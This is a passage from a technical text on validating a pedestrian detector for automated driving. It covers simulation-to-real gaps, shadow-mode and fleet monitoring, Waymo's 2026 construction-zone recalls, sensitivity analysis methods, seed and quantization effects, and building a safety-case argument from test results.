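| Real driving, general dataset | 11 | 45 |
| Real roadworks | 37 | 76 |
| Real roadworks and general driving | 37 | 78 |
| All three | 41 | 79 |

The camera-only detector learned almost nothing usable from simulation alone. The lidar detector did somewhat better, perhaps because the shape of a simulated barrier is closer to reality than its colours and shadows. However, adding the simulated scenes to real data helped both detectors. The simulated scenes also raised one model's score on photographs of American roadworks from 38.0 to 43.2.

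The second row measures covariate drift on a real road. In a construction zone, a detector trained on ordinary traffic scores far lower than one trained on such zones. The measured gap is probably somewhat too large, because all the real roadworks lie on one stretch of 6 to 7 km. Xie and colleagues divided the recordings into short sequences and assigned each one to training or testing, so the detectors trained on real roadworks were tested on other parts of the same site.

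These results concern training, so they do not prove that a simulated drift test misjudges a detector trained on real images, but they make it risky to assume that the test is accurate. The developer can check by comparing simulated and real results for conditions that are easy to record. Suppose simulated rain at night adds 2 percentage points to the miss rate and real rain at night adds 5. The simulator then understates the effect of the rain, and its result for a condition that nobody can safely record, such as a child running out in heavy rain, deserves little trust. If the simulated and real results agree for rain, darkness and low sun, the developer has some reason to trust the simulator for conditions that cannot be recorded safely.

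### Shadow mode and data from the fleet

Driving real cars can expose the detector to changes that nobody thought to inject. When a new version of the detector runs in shadow mode, software compares its output with the current version's on the same live images and saves the cases where they differ.

Checking only the images on which the old and new versions disagree reduces the amount of labelling. Suppose that people check all the disagreements from a month of driving and find 700 pedestrians whom only the new version detected and 300 whom only the old one detected. The new version then missed 400 fewer people, and nobody had to label the millions of images on which the versions agreed. But pedestrians whom both versions miss cause no disagreement, so the comparison can show which version is better but not whether either is good enough.

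The developer needs a signal from outside the detector to find objects it may have missed. The car can save the recording when the driver brakes hard while the detector reports an empty road, or when a radar echo has no matching detection box. If the new version would have made an emergency stop but the driver carried on unharmed, the stop would probably have been a false alarm. Shadow mode can't show what happens after a braking command, because the car never brakes on the new version's command.

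Klöss and colleagues use shadow mode before the software reaches a customer's car. Their partners run the old and new versions side by side on an emulated control unit connected to CARLA. Both versions get the same scenario, so engineers can trace a different braking command or a late reaction to a specific change in the software. This reveals side effects of an update, but the simulated road changes only if someone programs it to.

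For cars on the road, the project uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits, each attached to one claim in the safety case. The project's example is the rate of false alarms when detecting traffic cones. If the rate exceeds its limit, the claim is no longer valid, and the developer has to find the cause and repair the claim in the next development cycle. For the pedestrian detector, an indicator could be the number of times per 10,000 km that the driver brakes hard for pedestrians the detector missed. Unlike an ordinary drift alarm, which detects that the road looks different, this indicator would show that a safety claim no longer holds.

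A fleet that saves only difficult moments gives a distorted picture of the road. Half of the saved images could show people in odd poses even if few pedestrians have such poses. The developer should also save a small random sample of ordinary driving, to estimate how often each condition occurs and to supply data to the drift detector.

The kind of drift determines what retraining has to change. After covariate drift, the developer adds images of the new conditions. After prior drift, recalibrating the scores may be enough. After concept drift, the developer must first correct the old labels, because adding a thousand images of scooter riders labelled as pedestrians won't help much if ten thousand old ones are labelled differently. The developer also keeps ordinary images in the training data so that the model does not lose earlier abilities. Xie and colleagues included 174 episodes of normal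 highway driving for this reason. Because a retrained model is a new model, its developer has to repeat many of the earlier stages.

A fleet operator can find a problem quickly and still take a long time to fix it. Waymo recalled its robotaxi software in December 2025 because cars had passed stopped school buses. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, field monitoring had identified a case on 22 September in which a car slowed to 5 mph, then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. The recall covers software up to the release of 5 November, 44 days later. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed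 the fix.

### Construction zones and the Waymo recalls of 2026

Freeway construction zones are a hard case for drift validation because they are rare and can close a lane that was open the day before. But a driverless car that uses freeways will eventually encounter one, so its operational design domain (ODD) must include them.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's own account of its cars entering construction zones. In six events in Phoenix in April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken operational measures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. It began updating the software on 16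 June and returning to freeways on 25 June.

The update improved recognition of construction zones, changed their priority relative to other hazards and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also took steps to identify planned zones better and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department as calling them "an imminent hazard to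 public safety" and notes that the November incidents came after corrective actions for incidents in May. Waymo then paused driverless freeway driving in its other markets too.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. They cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo was still working on the remedy for closed lanes when it announced the recalls. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

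These documents do not show why the cars entered the closures in November. For the earlier events, the June recall gives two possible causes, which may both apply: the system gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or it failed to recognise the construction zone. Testing the learned model on images of cones and signs would reveal a recognition failure but not a wrong priority, because the model could detect every cone and the car could still drive between them. To find a wrong priority, a developer has to test the whole vehicle at a closure, preferably with another hazard nearby.

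A fleet-wide drift detector would be of little use here. If closures went from one frame in 100,000 to two, the Hellinger distance would be only about 0.0009, less than a tenth of the 0.010 alarm limit in the earlier example. Overall safety figures are no more sensitive. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) cites an analysis of federal data in which Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. That rate can fall even if the cars handle a rare situation badly, because they can still improve on nearly every mile they drive.

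For a rare event such as a closure, the developer therefore has to count closures rather than cars, just as it had to count pedestrians rather than frames. As with pedestrians, the developer needs 299 different closures without an error to support a 1% limit on the error rate. Even that limit may be too lenient, since a fleet of thousands of cars could meet far more than a hundred closures.

The developer can produce many of these closures by staging them on a test track or by replaying recorded ones with the cones moved, a sign missing or a truck hiding the first barrier. The car can also receive the locations of planned roadworks from the road authority, without relying on its camera to recognise them. That data will not include an emergency closure after a crash, so the tests need some closures whose locations the car has not received.

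Roadworks in city streets are also a problem for the pedestrian detector, because workers kneel, bend over or stand waist-deep in a trench, often behind a barrier and in bright clothing that few other pedestrians wear. Like wheelchair users, they are too rare to noticeably affect the overall miss rate, so the coverage table needs a separate row for them. Validation also needs an injected change in which a crew appears one morning in a street that was clear for months.

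## Parameter study: finding which settings and conditions change the result

Drift validation tests a few changes that the developer expects on the road. A parameter study varies settings and conditions more systematically. It might show that the pedestrian detector meets its 1% limit only at one threshold, or only while the sun is high.

A parameter study varies settings and conditions, not the model's weights, although "parameter" usually means a weight in machine learning. Engineers use "parameter study" for three different kinds of study.

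| What varies | Examples | What a new value requires |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings | Learning rate, number of passes through the data, random seed | Training the model again |
| Deployment settings | Detection threshold, camera exposure, number of bits per weight | Testing the trained model again |
| Scenario conditions | Speed, distance, rain, sun angle | New recordings or simulations |

The random seed is the number that starts the random number generator. It determines the network's starting weights and the order of the training images.

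If a training or deployment setting causes a poor result, the developer can change the setting. If rain causes it, the developer has to improve the detector or narrow the operational design domain (ODD).

### The steps of a study

1. The developer chooses a safety measure, such as the share of pedestrians within 40 m that the detector misses.
2. The developer lists the factors, meaning everything the study will vary, and takes their ranges from the ODD.
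3. A cheap screening with few tests per factor shows which factors hardly matter.
4. The developer studies the remaining factors closely and in combination.
5. The developer fixes the settings and confirms the result on data that played no part in choosing them.

A badly chosen measure spoils all the later steps. Bench2Drive, a widely used benchmark in the CARLA simulator, tests driving software on 220 short routes. Its driving score multiplies the share of each route completed by a penalty for every infraction. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives the penalties as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for driving too slowly. Under one of the benchmark's two protocols, the penalties for slowness accumulate. A car that finishes a route but is penalized twice for slowness scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, slightly less than the 50% for a car that finishes after hitting a pedestrian.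 Changing only the protocol moved one model's score from 65.89 to 73.86.

*Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that the benchmark's comfort score mostly measures how long a car stands still, with a correlation of 0.97 across eight models. In *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026), the driving software with the fourth-highest driving score was the worst at deciding whether to stop or continue. For the detector, the miss rate in each condition is a better measure than any overall score of this kind, provided the developer also reports false alarms.

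Some ranges come directly from the ODD, such as speeds up to 60 km/h. Others come from data sheets. Scholz and colleagues took the ranges of sensor bias, gain and noise for their motor-control network from the specifications of typical current sensors. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) describes the initial list of factors as a set of assumptions about what might matter, which developers refine as they examine crash records and driving data.

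Describing a scenario with a few numbers also leaves out detail. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compares several ways to describe a car cutting into a lane. One replaces the car's changing acceleration with its average, so a driver who brakes hard and then releases the pedal is represented as braking gently throughout. Assuming that a pedestrian always walks at 1.5 m/s is a similar simplification, because a real child may stop halfway across.

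### Why changing one thing at a time misleads

Suppose an early version of the detector misses 1% of pedestrians on dry roads at a threshold of 0.5. The developer considers raising the threshold to 0.6 to reduce false alarms, and tests both values in dry weather and in rain.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1% | 2% |
| Rain | 3% | 12% |

A developer who varied one factor at a time would measure miss rates of 1% at baseline, 2% with the higher threshold and 3% in rain, but would not measure the 12% that occurs with both. Adding the two increases to the baseline would predict 1 + 1 + 2 = 4% for the combination. Multiplying the effects (twice as many misses from the threshold, three times as many from rain) would predict 6%, still only half the true figure.

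The extra 8 points are an interaction, meaning the effect of one factor depends on the value of another. A plausible explanation is that rain lowers the scores of many pedestrians from about 0.9 to between 0.5 and 0.6, which is just above the old threshold but below the new one.

Scholz and colleagues varied one disturbance at a time. For most disturbances, at least 95% of the network's position estimates stayed within the 3° tolerance, but a constant sensor bias could cause larger errors. Their results do not show what happens when a sensor has both a bias and the wrong gain, which could easily happen as a sensor ages.

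### Factorial designs and Latin hypercubes

A full factorial design tests every combination of the chosen values. With two values per factor, two factors need four tests, as in the table, and ten factors need 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With five values per factor, ten factors need almost ten million tests.

A fractional factorial design saves tests by running only some of the combinations, but it can confuse an interaction with the effect of another factor. Suppose the developer adds number precision as a third factor and runs four of the eight combinations:

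| Threshold | Weather | Precision | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Dry | Reduced | 1% |
| 0.6 | Dry | Full | 2% |
| 0.5 | Rain | Full | 3% |
| 0.6 | Rain | Reduced | 12% |

The average miss rate is 6.5% with reduced precision and 2.5% with full precision. This 4-point difference comes entirely from the interaction between threshold and rain, because precision has no effect in this example. Fractional designs are therefore good for finding factors that may matter, which the developer then has to check by running the missing combinations.

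Factorial designs also test only a few values of each factor. Latin hypercube sampling spreads the tests over the whole range. For *n* tests, the developer divides every factor's range into *n* equal slices and arranges the tests so that each slice occurs exactly once. Here are five tests with three factors:

| Test | Speed (10–60 km/h) | Distance (10–40 m) | Rain (0–10 mm/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 31 | 5.2 |
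| 2 | 27 | 12 | 8.9 |
| 3 | 35 | 38 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 46 | 19 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 58 | 25 | 6.7 |

A grid with five values per factor would take 125 tests. The sample covers each factor well on its own but can leave large gaps between the combinations it tests. None of these five tests combines high speed with the heaviest rain, so the developer has to add such dangerous combinations separately, as in the coverage table.

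### Morris screening and Sobol indices

Morris screening is a cheap way to rank many factors. The developer starts from a random combination of values, changes one factor by a fixed step and repeats the test. From there, the developer changes the next factor, and so on until every factor has changed once. With *k* factors, one such path takes *k* + 1 tests. Each step gives an elementary effect:

elementary effect = (result after the step − result before it) / size of the step

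Ten paths through twelve factors take 10 × 13 = 130 tests and give ten elementary effects for each factor. A large average, ignoring the signs, means that the factor matters. A large spread means that the factor interacts with others or that its effect is not proportional. In the example, changing the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 counts as one step, and its effect is 1 point if the weather is dry at that step and 9 points if it is raining.

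Sobol indices take more tests and divide the variation in the result among the factors. The first-order index of factor *i* is

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

Here *Y* is the miss rate and *X_i* is the factor. The developer fixes the factor at one value, averages the miss rate over all the other factors, and repeats this for each of the factor's other values. The index is the variance of these averages divided by the total variance of the miss rate.

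If all four cells of the threshold table are equally likely, the mean miss rate is 4.5% and the variance is 19.25. Averaged over the weather, the miss rate is 2% at the lower threshold and 7% at the higher one. These two averages have a variance of 6.25, so the threshold's index is 6.25 / 19.25 ≈ 0.32. The averages for weather are 1.5% and 7.5%, with a variance of 9, so weather's index is 9 / 19.25 ≈ 0.47. The two indices add up to 0.79, and the remaining 0.21 comes from the interaction between threshold and weather.

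The indices depend on how often each value occurs. If it rains during only 10% of driving, the threshold's index falls to 0.15, although the detector hasn't changed. *Toward a Methodology for the Verification and Validation of AI-Based Systems* proposes a probabilistic model of the ODD, which could supply realistic frequencies.

An index also measures how much the result varies, not how dangerous it is. If the detector missed 12% of pedestrians in all four cells, there would be no variance to divide among the parameters, and a developer who looked only at indices would overlook the missed pedestrians.

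Developers often use the two methods in succession. *A Simulation of Ageing and Care Accessibility in Italian Inner Areas* (2025) screened its factors with ten Morris paths and then calculated Sobol indices from 2,000 runs. For the detector, each run would have to measure a miss rate. At 1,000 encounters per run, 2,000 runs would need two million encounters. That many is realistic only in simulation, so the results would be subject to the gap between simulated and real roads.

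### How much depends on the random seed

Training the same network on the same data with a different seed gives different weights. *Order Matters* (2026) trained four general object detectors three times each and found standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.15 points in average precision, on scores of about 50. The improvements it reports range from 0.4 to 1.1 points, and each is more than three times the standard deviation for the same detector, so seed variation is unlikely to explain them. Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, but the agreement across all four detectors is reassuring.

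A detector's average score can stay stable across training seeds while its score in a rare condition varies more. Over five trainings with different seeds, the invented detector might miss 0.5% to 0.6% of all pedestrians, but 0.7% to 1.9% of those in night rain. Few training images show night rain, so the five networks can differ more in how they handle it. The developer should therefore report the seed-to-seed spread for each condition.

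Collisions in driving tests are rare too, and small counts are hard to compare. In *MOVER* (2026), one version of a driving model had 18 collisions in 15,357 checks of its planned path, and another had 29. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in seven, even though the first count is more than a third lower. This calculation treats the collisions as independent, so the evidence may be weaker still. *MOVER* retrained its models with three seeds for the simulator tests but not for these checks. It also advises readers to ignore differences of a few millimetres in path error between separately trained models.

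Many published results come from a single training run. *Auto-JEPA* (2026) states that its benchmark figures describe one trained model, partly because the full evaluation is resource-intensive. Those figures are enough to describe that model. A car maker also releases one particular set of weights, which needs its own test regardless of the results from other seeds. The spread across seeds matters when the developer compares two training settings or wants to know how much the next retraining could change the miss rate.

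Other kinds of randomness can look like an effect of training. In *DriveDNA* (2026), which studies how to recognise driving styles, one random seed at first controlled both the training and the choice of test drives. One model's gain was 1.16 nats, a unit for how well predicted probabilities fit the data. With the test drives fixed, the same model gained only 0.07 nats, so almost all of the original gain had come from the choice of drives.

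Keeping the test data fixed makes the comparison fair, but it does not show how the score would change with different items. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) points out that repeating a test with new seeds on the same items does not measure this uncertainty, which is usually the larger source of error. For example, testing ten training runs on the same 299 pedestrians still gives a sample of only 299 pedestrians.

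Simulators can add their own randomness. *Beyond Infraction Scores* ran one CARLA scenario five times with the same software and the same traffic seed, and got two driving scores, 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical up to a collision, after which the physics calculation diverged. A developer who ran each setting once could mistake such a difference for an effect of the setting.

### Thresholds, cameras and fewer bits

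Deployment settings are cheaper to study because the developer does not have to train the network again. For a threshold, the developer measures misses and false alarms over a range of values and looks for a region where small changes do little harm. Suppose the early detector misses these shares of pedestrians in rain:

| Threshold | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed in rain | 2.6% | 2.8% | 3.0% | 5.5% | 12% |

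The miss rate rises steeply when the threshold goes above 0.50. If a later step lowers every score by 0.05, the effect is the same as raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.55, and the miss rate nearly doubles. With a threshold of 0.45, the same shift would add only 0.2 points to the miss rate. The developer may therefore prefer 0.45 if the extra false alarms are tolerable.

Camera processing can change the result just as much. Halving the image resolution saves computing time but halves every pedestrian's height in pixels, much as doubling the distance would. In *Moving Like a Human* (2026), a small person detector for drones found 80% of people 32 to 72 pixels tall, but only 59% of those 12 to 20 pixels tall. The camera's mounting matters too. *NCGR* (2026) tested one trained detector with its cameras turned by up to 15° and moved by up to 10 cm. Four random sets of misalignments gave similar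 scores, so a single set would have been representative in that test.

Number precision is probably the deployment setting with the most published results. Engineers often quantize a network, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits so that it runs faster on the car's computer. A common format, INT8, has 256 levels. If they cover the range from −1 to 1, neighbouring levels are about 0.008 apart. If one rare value widens the range to ±10, they are about 0.08 apart, and small differences between ordinary values disappear. If the range is too narrow, large values get cut off.

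Engineers call the choice of this range "calibration", which is unrelated to the calibration of confidence scores. In *Moving Like a Human*, the full-precision detector had an average precision of 0.702. The INT8 version reached 0.694 with a well-chosen range, but the same weights reached only 0.361 with the software library's default method, and the developer received no warning.

The loss can also affect one kind of error more than another. *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026) quantized a large detector for road users such as pedestrians and cyclists. The share of its detections that were correct fell from 72% to 55%. A model about a quarter of the size, which had learned to imitate the large one, reached 75% after quantization. All the quantized models found about 42% of the road users, so a comparison of missed people alone would have shown no difference between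 them. (A recall of 42% would of course be hopeless for an emergency brake.)

*MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a speed benchmark for in-car computers, requires quantized object detectors to keep 99.9% of their original accuracy. Because this rule applies to an overall score, it can allow a much larger loss in one driving condition. Suppose a developer applied the same rule to the share of pedestrians that the invented detector finds. If that share was originally 99%, it could fall by 0.1 percentage points overall. If the whole loss fell on night rain, which is 4% of driving, the miss rate there could rise by about 2.5 points, from 1% to 3.5%.

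Results from one chip may not carry over to another. *Is INT8 Portable?* (2026), from a group that includes the Korea Automotive Technology Institute, ran the same quantized models with the same scale factors on seven classes of hardware, and the outputs differed. This is a particular problem for cars in which two computers check each other by comparing results, because a mismatch could come from a difference between the chips rather than a fault. It is another reason to run the tests on the car's own computer.

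Scholz and colleagues treat these losses as a budget. Their network passes through four steps on its way to the motor controller, and the errors must stay within a limit:

E_import + E_quantization + E_optimization + E_code ≤ E_allowed

The team allows an error of 1° in rotor angle, or about 0.017 in the network's output. With 9 to 14 bits after the binary point, more than 95% of the output errors were within ±0.005. The team also set a limit on the mean squared error, but it corresponds to roughly 4°, which is much too loose for the 1° limit. The measured value corresponds to about 0.1°, so the error is within the 1° limit on average, but this doesn't show how large the remaining few per cent of errors were. The team also assumed, without testing, that code generation adds no error.

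### The fixed-point study in AutoDevSafeOps

The number-precision study in AutoDevSafeOps concerns a trajectory planner that calculates the car's path from formulas rather than with a learned model, so its result doesn't show how fewer bits would affect a neural network. The study is still a useful example of method because the researchers fixed the tolerance in advance. In *Exploration of Efficient Computation for Trajectory Planning via Fixed-Point Arithmetic*, Xu and Membarth (2024) allowed a deviation of 2 cm, which they equate with the precision of a lidar, for paths of up to 50 m driven within three seconds.

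Klöss and colleagues generated random start and end conditions, with speeds up to 40 m/s and accelerations up to 20 m/s², and calculated each path in both ordinary floating-point and fixed-point numbers. A fixed-point number has a set number of bits before and after the binary point. They report that a 32-bit fixed-point format with one bit for the sign, 10 for the whole number and 21 for the fraction kept the deviation between the two versions to at most 2 cm.

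Twenty-one bits resolve half a thousandth of a millimetre, much finer than the 2 cm tolerance. Part of the reason for this precision is that the planner multiplies one of its coefficients by the fifth power of time, which is 3⁵ = 243 after three seconds. With only 12 bits for the fraction, a rounding error of 0.00012 in that coefficient would grow to 3 cm.

Random tests cannot guarantee a maximum difference. Xu and Membarth repeated the comparison 100 times for the curve that describes the road's course. If 100 random cases all stay within the tolerance, up to 3% of cases could still exceed it, at 95% confidence. Engineers could in principle calculate a strict bound for the planner instead, because it consists of known formulas. This is much harder for a large network.

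A follow-up paper, *Energy- and Runtime-Efficient Trajectory Planning via SIMD Vectorization with Precision Reduction* (Xu, Lucente and Membarth, 2026), used shorter floating-point numbers and processed several at once. The 32-bit planner ran 1.9 times as fast as the conventional 64-bit version and used 44% less energy, but the 16-bit planner was unreliable in critical scenarios. The effect of number precision evidently depends on the driving situation, just as the effect of the detector's threshold depends on rain.

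### Scenario sweeps and the search for failures

A scenario sweep varies the driving conditions while keeping the software fixed. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) applies sensitivity analysis to a simulated emergency brake with three sensor channels. At higher speeds, all three channels had shorter detection distances and the car took longer distances to brake, so collisions became more frequent and more severe. The main cause of late detection was debouncing, which means waiting until a sensor has confirmed an object several times.

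The framework rules out the obvious remedy, a shorter wait, because debouncing keeps false braking rare. A sensitivity analysis can show which setting has the most influence, but the developer still has to consider what else that setting does.

A sweep meant to isolate one condition should change only that condition. *Fail2Drive* (2026) pairs each altered route in CARLA with an ordinary route at the same place with an equivalent traffic situation. If the software fails only on the altered route, the alteration is the likely cause. Each pair needs several runs, however, because the simulator's results are not fully repeatable.

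Sweeps quickly become too large to run in full. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) uses only four numbers to describe one car following another: the two speeds, the gap and the acceleration of the other car. Combining their values gives 60,480 scenarios. At one minute each, these would take 42 days to run, and adding a fifth number with ten possible values would extend that to more than a year.

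Adaptive search uses the results so far to choose the next test. If the detector finds a pedestrian at 30 m in light rain with a score of 0.9, and one at 35 m in heavier rain with a score of 0.55, the next tests should lie near the second case, where the detector is closer to failing. A few tests elsewhere keep the search from getting stuck in one region. Klöss and colleagues used evolutionary methods, which repeatedly alter the most promising test cases, to find small image changes that change a network's output.

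Random sampling rarely finds hazards that arise only when several conditions coincide. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, give the example of an obstacle that is dangerous only if other obstacles stand in particular places. In their framework for robot navigation, one language model proposes a scenario, another criticises it, and a simulator runs the improved version. Depending on the result, the next scenario is either a variation of that one or a new one. They report that this finds more hazards than the methods they compared it with.

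An adaptive search concentrates its tests where failures are likely, so the share of tests that fail does not measure the failure rate on the road. If the search finds 400 missed pedestrians in 1,000 tests, that does not mean the detector misses 40% of pedestrians in real driving. To find the real rate, the developer has to estimate how often each dangerous combination occurs on the road, or measure the rate separately on a representative sample.

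### Tuning on the test set

The best result from a parameter study can make a system look safer than it is, because that combination of settings may have passed by luck. Suppose a team tries 50 combinations on the same 299 pedestrians, and every combination has a true miss rate of 1.5%. Each one has about a 1.1% chance of passing with no misses. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one combination passes would be 42%. The real chance is probably lower because all the combinations face the same pedestrians, but it is still much higher than 1.1%.

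Training with several seeds and keeping the best network has the same effect. The team should therefore use the validation data to make all these choices, like any other choice between variants. If the detector then fails the final test and the team adjusts the threshold in response, the next attempt needs fresh test data.

Like the original test data, the fresh data should come from districts that the training data does not cover. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) reports that a driving model did much worse in CARLA when its training data excluded the test town.

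### Conditions that nobody listed

Like a coverage table, a parameter sweep covers only the factors on its list. If no simulated pedestrian carried an umbrella, even a million simulations would contain no information about pedestrians who do. Umbrellas would not have even a small Sobol index, because the indices divide up only the variation that the listed factors produce.

Adaptive search has the same limit if it only combines listed factors. Language models can propose objects and situations the developer did not list, but the simulator has to be able to represent them. Hodge and colleagues note that an ODD description may not capture every possible scenario, so taking the factors from the ODD does not guarantee a complete list.

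Road recordings can show that the parameter study left out a factor. If the sweep predicts a miss rate of 1% for light rain at 30 km/h but labelled recordings from those conditions show 4%, the listed factors do not explain the difference. The developer can then look for something the missed pedestrians have in common, such as umbrellas, and add it to the next study. This works only for conditions that appear in the recordings, and only if someone has labelled the pedestrians the detector missed.

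## From stage results to a release decision

Each of the five stages ends with a result, such as four missed pedestrians in 1,000, and a criterion for judging it. Someone at the car maker still has to decide whether to sell the car, and to do that they need to show how the results support a claim about its safety. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides such reasoning into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, and evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a test report. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim.

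### A small argument for the pedestrian detector

In the invented example, the detector failed its uncertainty analysis in night rain, where it missed 31 of 1,000 pedestrians at a threshold of 0.5. If the developer removes night rain from the ODD for the first release, the assurance argument covers three conditions.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector misses at most 1% of pedestrians within 40 m on dry days, rainy days and dry nights, and the car tolerates the remaining errors |
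| Assumptions | Production cars have the same camera as the test cars. The car recognises night rain, switches pedestrian braking off and tells the driver. The weights stay the same after release |
| Evidence: data quality | At most 1% of pedestrians in the test images have no box, and no test district supplied training images |
| Evidence: uncertainty analysis | The detector missed 1, 3 and 4 of 1,000 pedestrians in the three conditions, with a calibration error of 0.02 to 0.04 |
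| Evidence: distribution checks | The monitor gave no false warning in 30 hours of driving |
| Evidence: drift validation | When the lens slowly clouds over, an alarm comes within nine weeks |
| Evidence: parameter study | The miss rate stays below 1% for thresholds from 0.45 to 0.55, including after compression |
| Doubt | The labellers may have overlooked the same people as the detector |

A detector with a true miss rate of 1% would have about a 3% chance of missing four or fewer people in 1,000, so the low counts support the claim. But this holds only if the test counted every pedestrian, and the doubt in the last row is about whether it did. Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater. The developer has to refute it, narrow the claim or hold back the release.

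To investigate, the developer could add a thermal camera, which shows people by their body heat even if they wear dark coats, and drive through the test districts at night. Suppose the camera records 2,000 pedestrians. People who label the ordinary images put boxes around 1,980 of them and overlook 20. The detector misses 8 of the 1,980, a rate of 0.4%, but it also misses 12 of the 20 that the labelers overlooked. In total, it misses 20 of the 2,000 pedestrians, so its true miss rate is 1.0%. That leaves no margin for sampling error, so the developer can no longer support the claim for dry nights.

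Both stages met their criteria here. Exactly 1% of the pedestrians had no box, which the data quality criterion allows, and the measured miss rate was less than half the limit. The claim still fails because the pedestrians without boxes were the ones who mattered most for measuring the miss rate.

### Criteria that match the hazards

Concluding that a system is safe enough because it passed every stage requires four premises: the criteria match the hazards, the pieces of evidence are independent, the tests represent real road conditions, and the vehicle tolerates the remaining errors. An assessor who is 95% sure of each premise may be only 80% sure that all four hold, because the four 5% doubts can add up.

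A good way to test whether the verification stages match the hazards is to start from known weaknesses of neural networks. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) derives a hazard and a safety goal from each of five such weaknesses. For example, poor performance in unseen conditions can lead to a collision with an undetected object. The distribution checks and drift validation at least partly address that hazard.

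Another listed weakness is slow processing, which makes the car brake too late. None of the criteria in the detector's argument limits processing time. At 60 km/h, an extra half second of processing on the car's own computer would add 8.3 m of travel before braking and increase the stopping distance from 36 m to about 44 m. The detector could still pass all five stages, because they score what it finds but not how quickly it finds it.

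Pavlitska and colleagues also consider attackers, who might put a sticker on a vehicle so that the network classifies the road as empty. Tests with rain, blur and darkness do not cover such attacks, so the developer needs a separate threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for cars. The list of hazards in their analysis mostly applies to an emergency brake in a car with an attentive driver, but the risk ratings do not, because they are judgements about a car that drives itself.

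### Two safeguards that fail together

Suppose the car also has a radar monitor, which warns the braking logic when an echo has no matching box. The detector misses 1% of pedestrians, and in tests the monitor overlooked 10% of the people the detector had missed. The share of pedestrians whom both overlook seems to be

0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%

This is correct only if the 10% also holds for the misses that could end in a collision. Many of the misses in the test may have been adults on an open pavement, where a radar has an easy task. A person who steps out between parked cars is harder for both safeguards, because the camera sees only part of the body and the strong echoes from the cars can hide the person's weak one. If the monitor overlooks 60% of the misses that matter, the result is

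0.01 × 0.60 = 0.006, or 0.6%

This is six times the first figure, although neither the detector nor the monitor has become worse at the task it was tested on.

Testing the detector and monitor together avoids the problem and takes few extra encounters. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor overlooks at most 10% of the detector's misses, the developer needs 29 misses, all of which the monitor catches. If the detector misses 1% of pedestrians, collecting those 29 takes about 2,900 encounters. To show directly, with the same confidence, that the pair overlooks at most 0.1% of pedestrians, the developer needs 2,995 encounters, with at least one of the two responding in each. This second test doesn't assume that the detector and monitor are independent, but it must still include enough people stepping out between parked cars.

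The five stages can also fail together. Suppose each stage has a 20% chance of overlooking a certain dangerous weakness. If these chances were independent, the probability that all five overlook it would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the labels omit the people the detector misses. In that case, the miss counts would look good in every stage that uses the labels, and the distribution checks would flag nothing unusual, because the images are ordinary. The probability that all five stages overlook the weakness is then at least 5%, more than 150 times as high. Five reports that rely on the same labels are therefore much weaker evidence than five independent ones, and the thermal camera is valuable because it does not depend on those labels.

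### Tests that represent the road

A test result applies only to the conditions in which the developer obtained it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* defines these conditions narrowly. One of its examples is dry, daytime urban driving at signalised intersections, at 10 to 15 m/s, with one software version. A neighbouring speed band counts as a separate case.

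The paper also shows how a long run without failures can be misleading. It calculates the lowest confidence that an assessor could justify from the same data. If the assessor is certain that successive decisions are independent, this confidence keeps rising as failure-free decisions accumulate. If the assessor has some doubt about independence, it rises at first but eventually falls towards zero, because a long stretch of easy conditions, such as quiet roads, could also explain a very long run without failures.

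Official tests can have gaps too. According to a UN session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, Germany proposed UN work on emergency braking for pedestrians at night, based on research by its federal highway institute, and several delegations responded positively. A developer who took test conditions only from the approval rules could therefore fail to test at night, when pedestrians are hardest to see.

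### What the vehicle can tolerate

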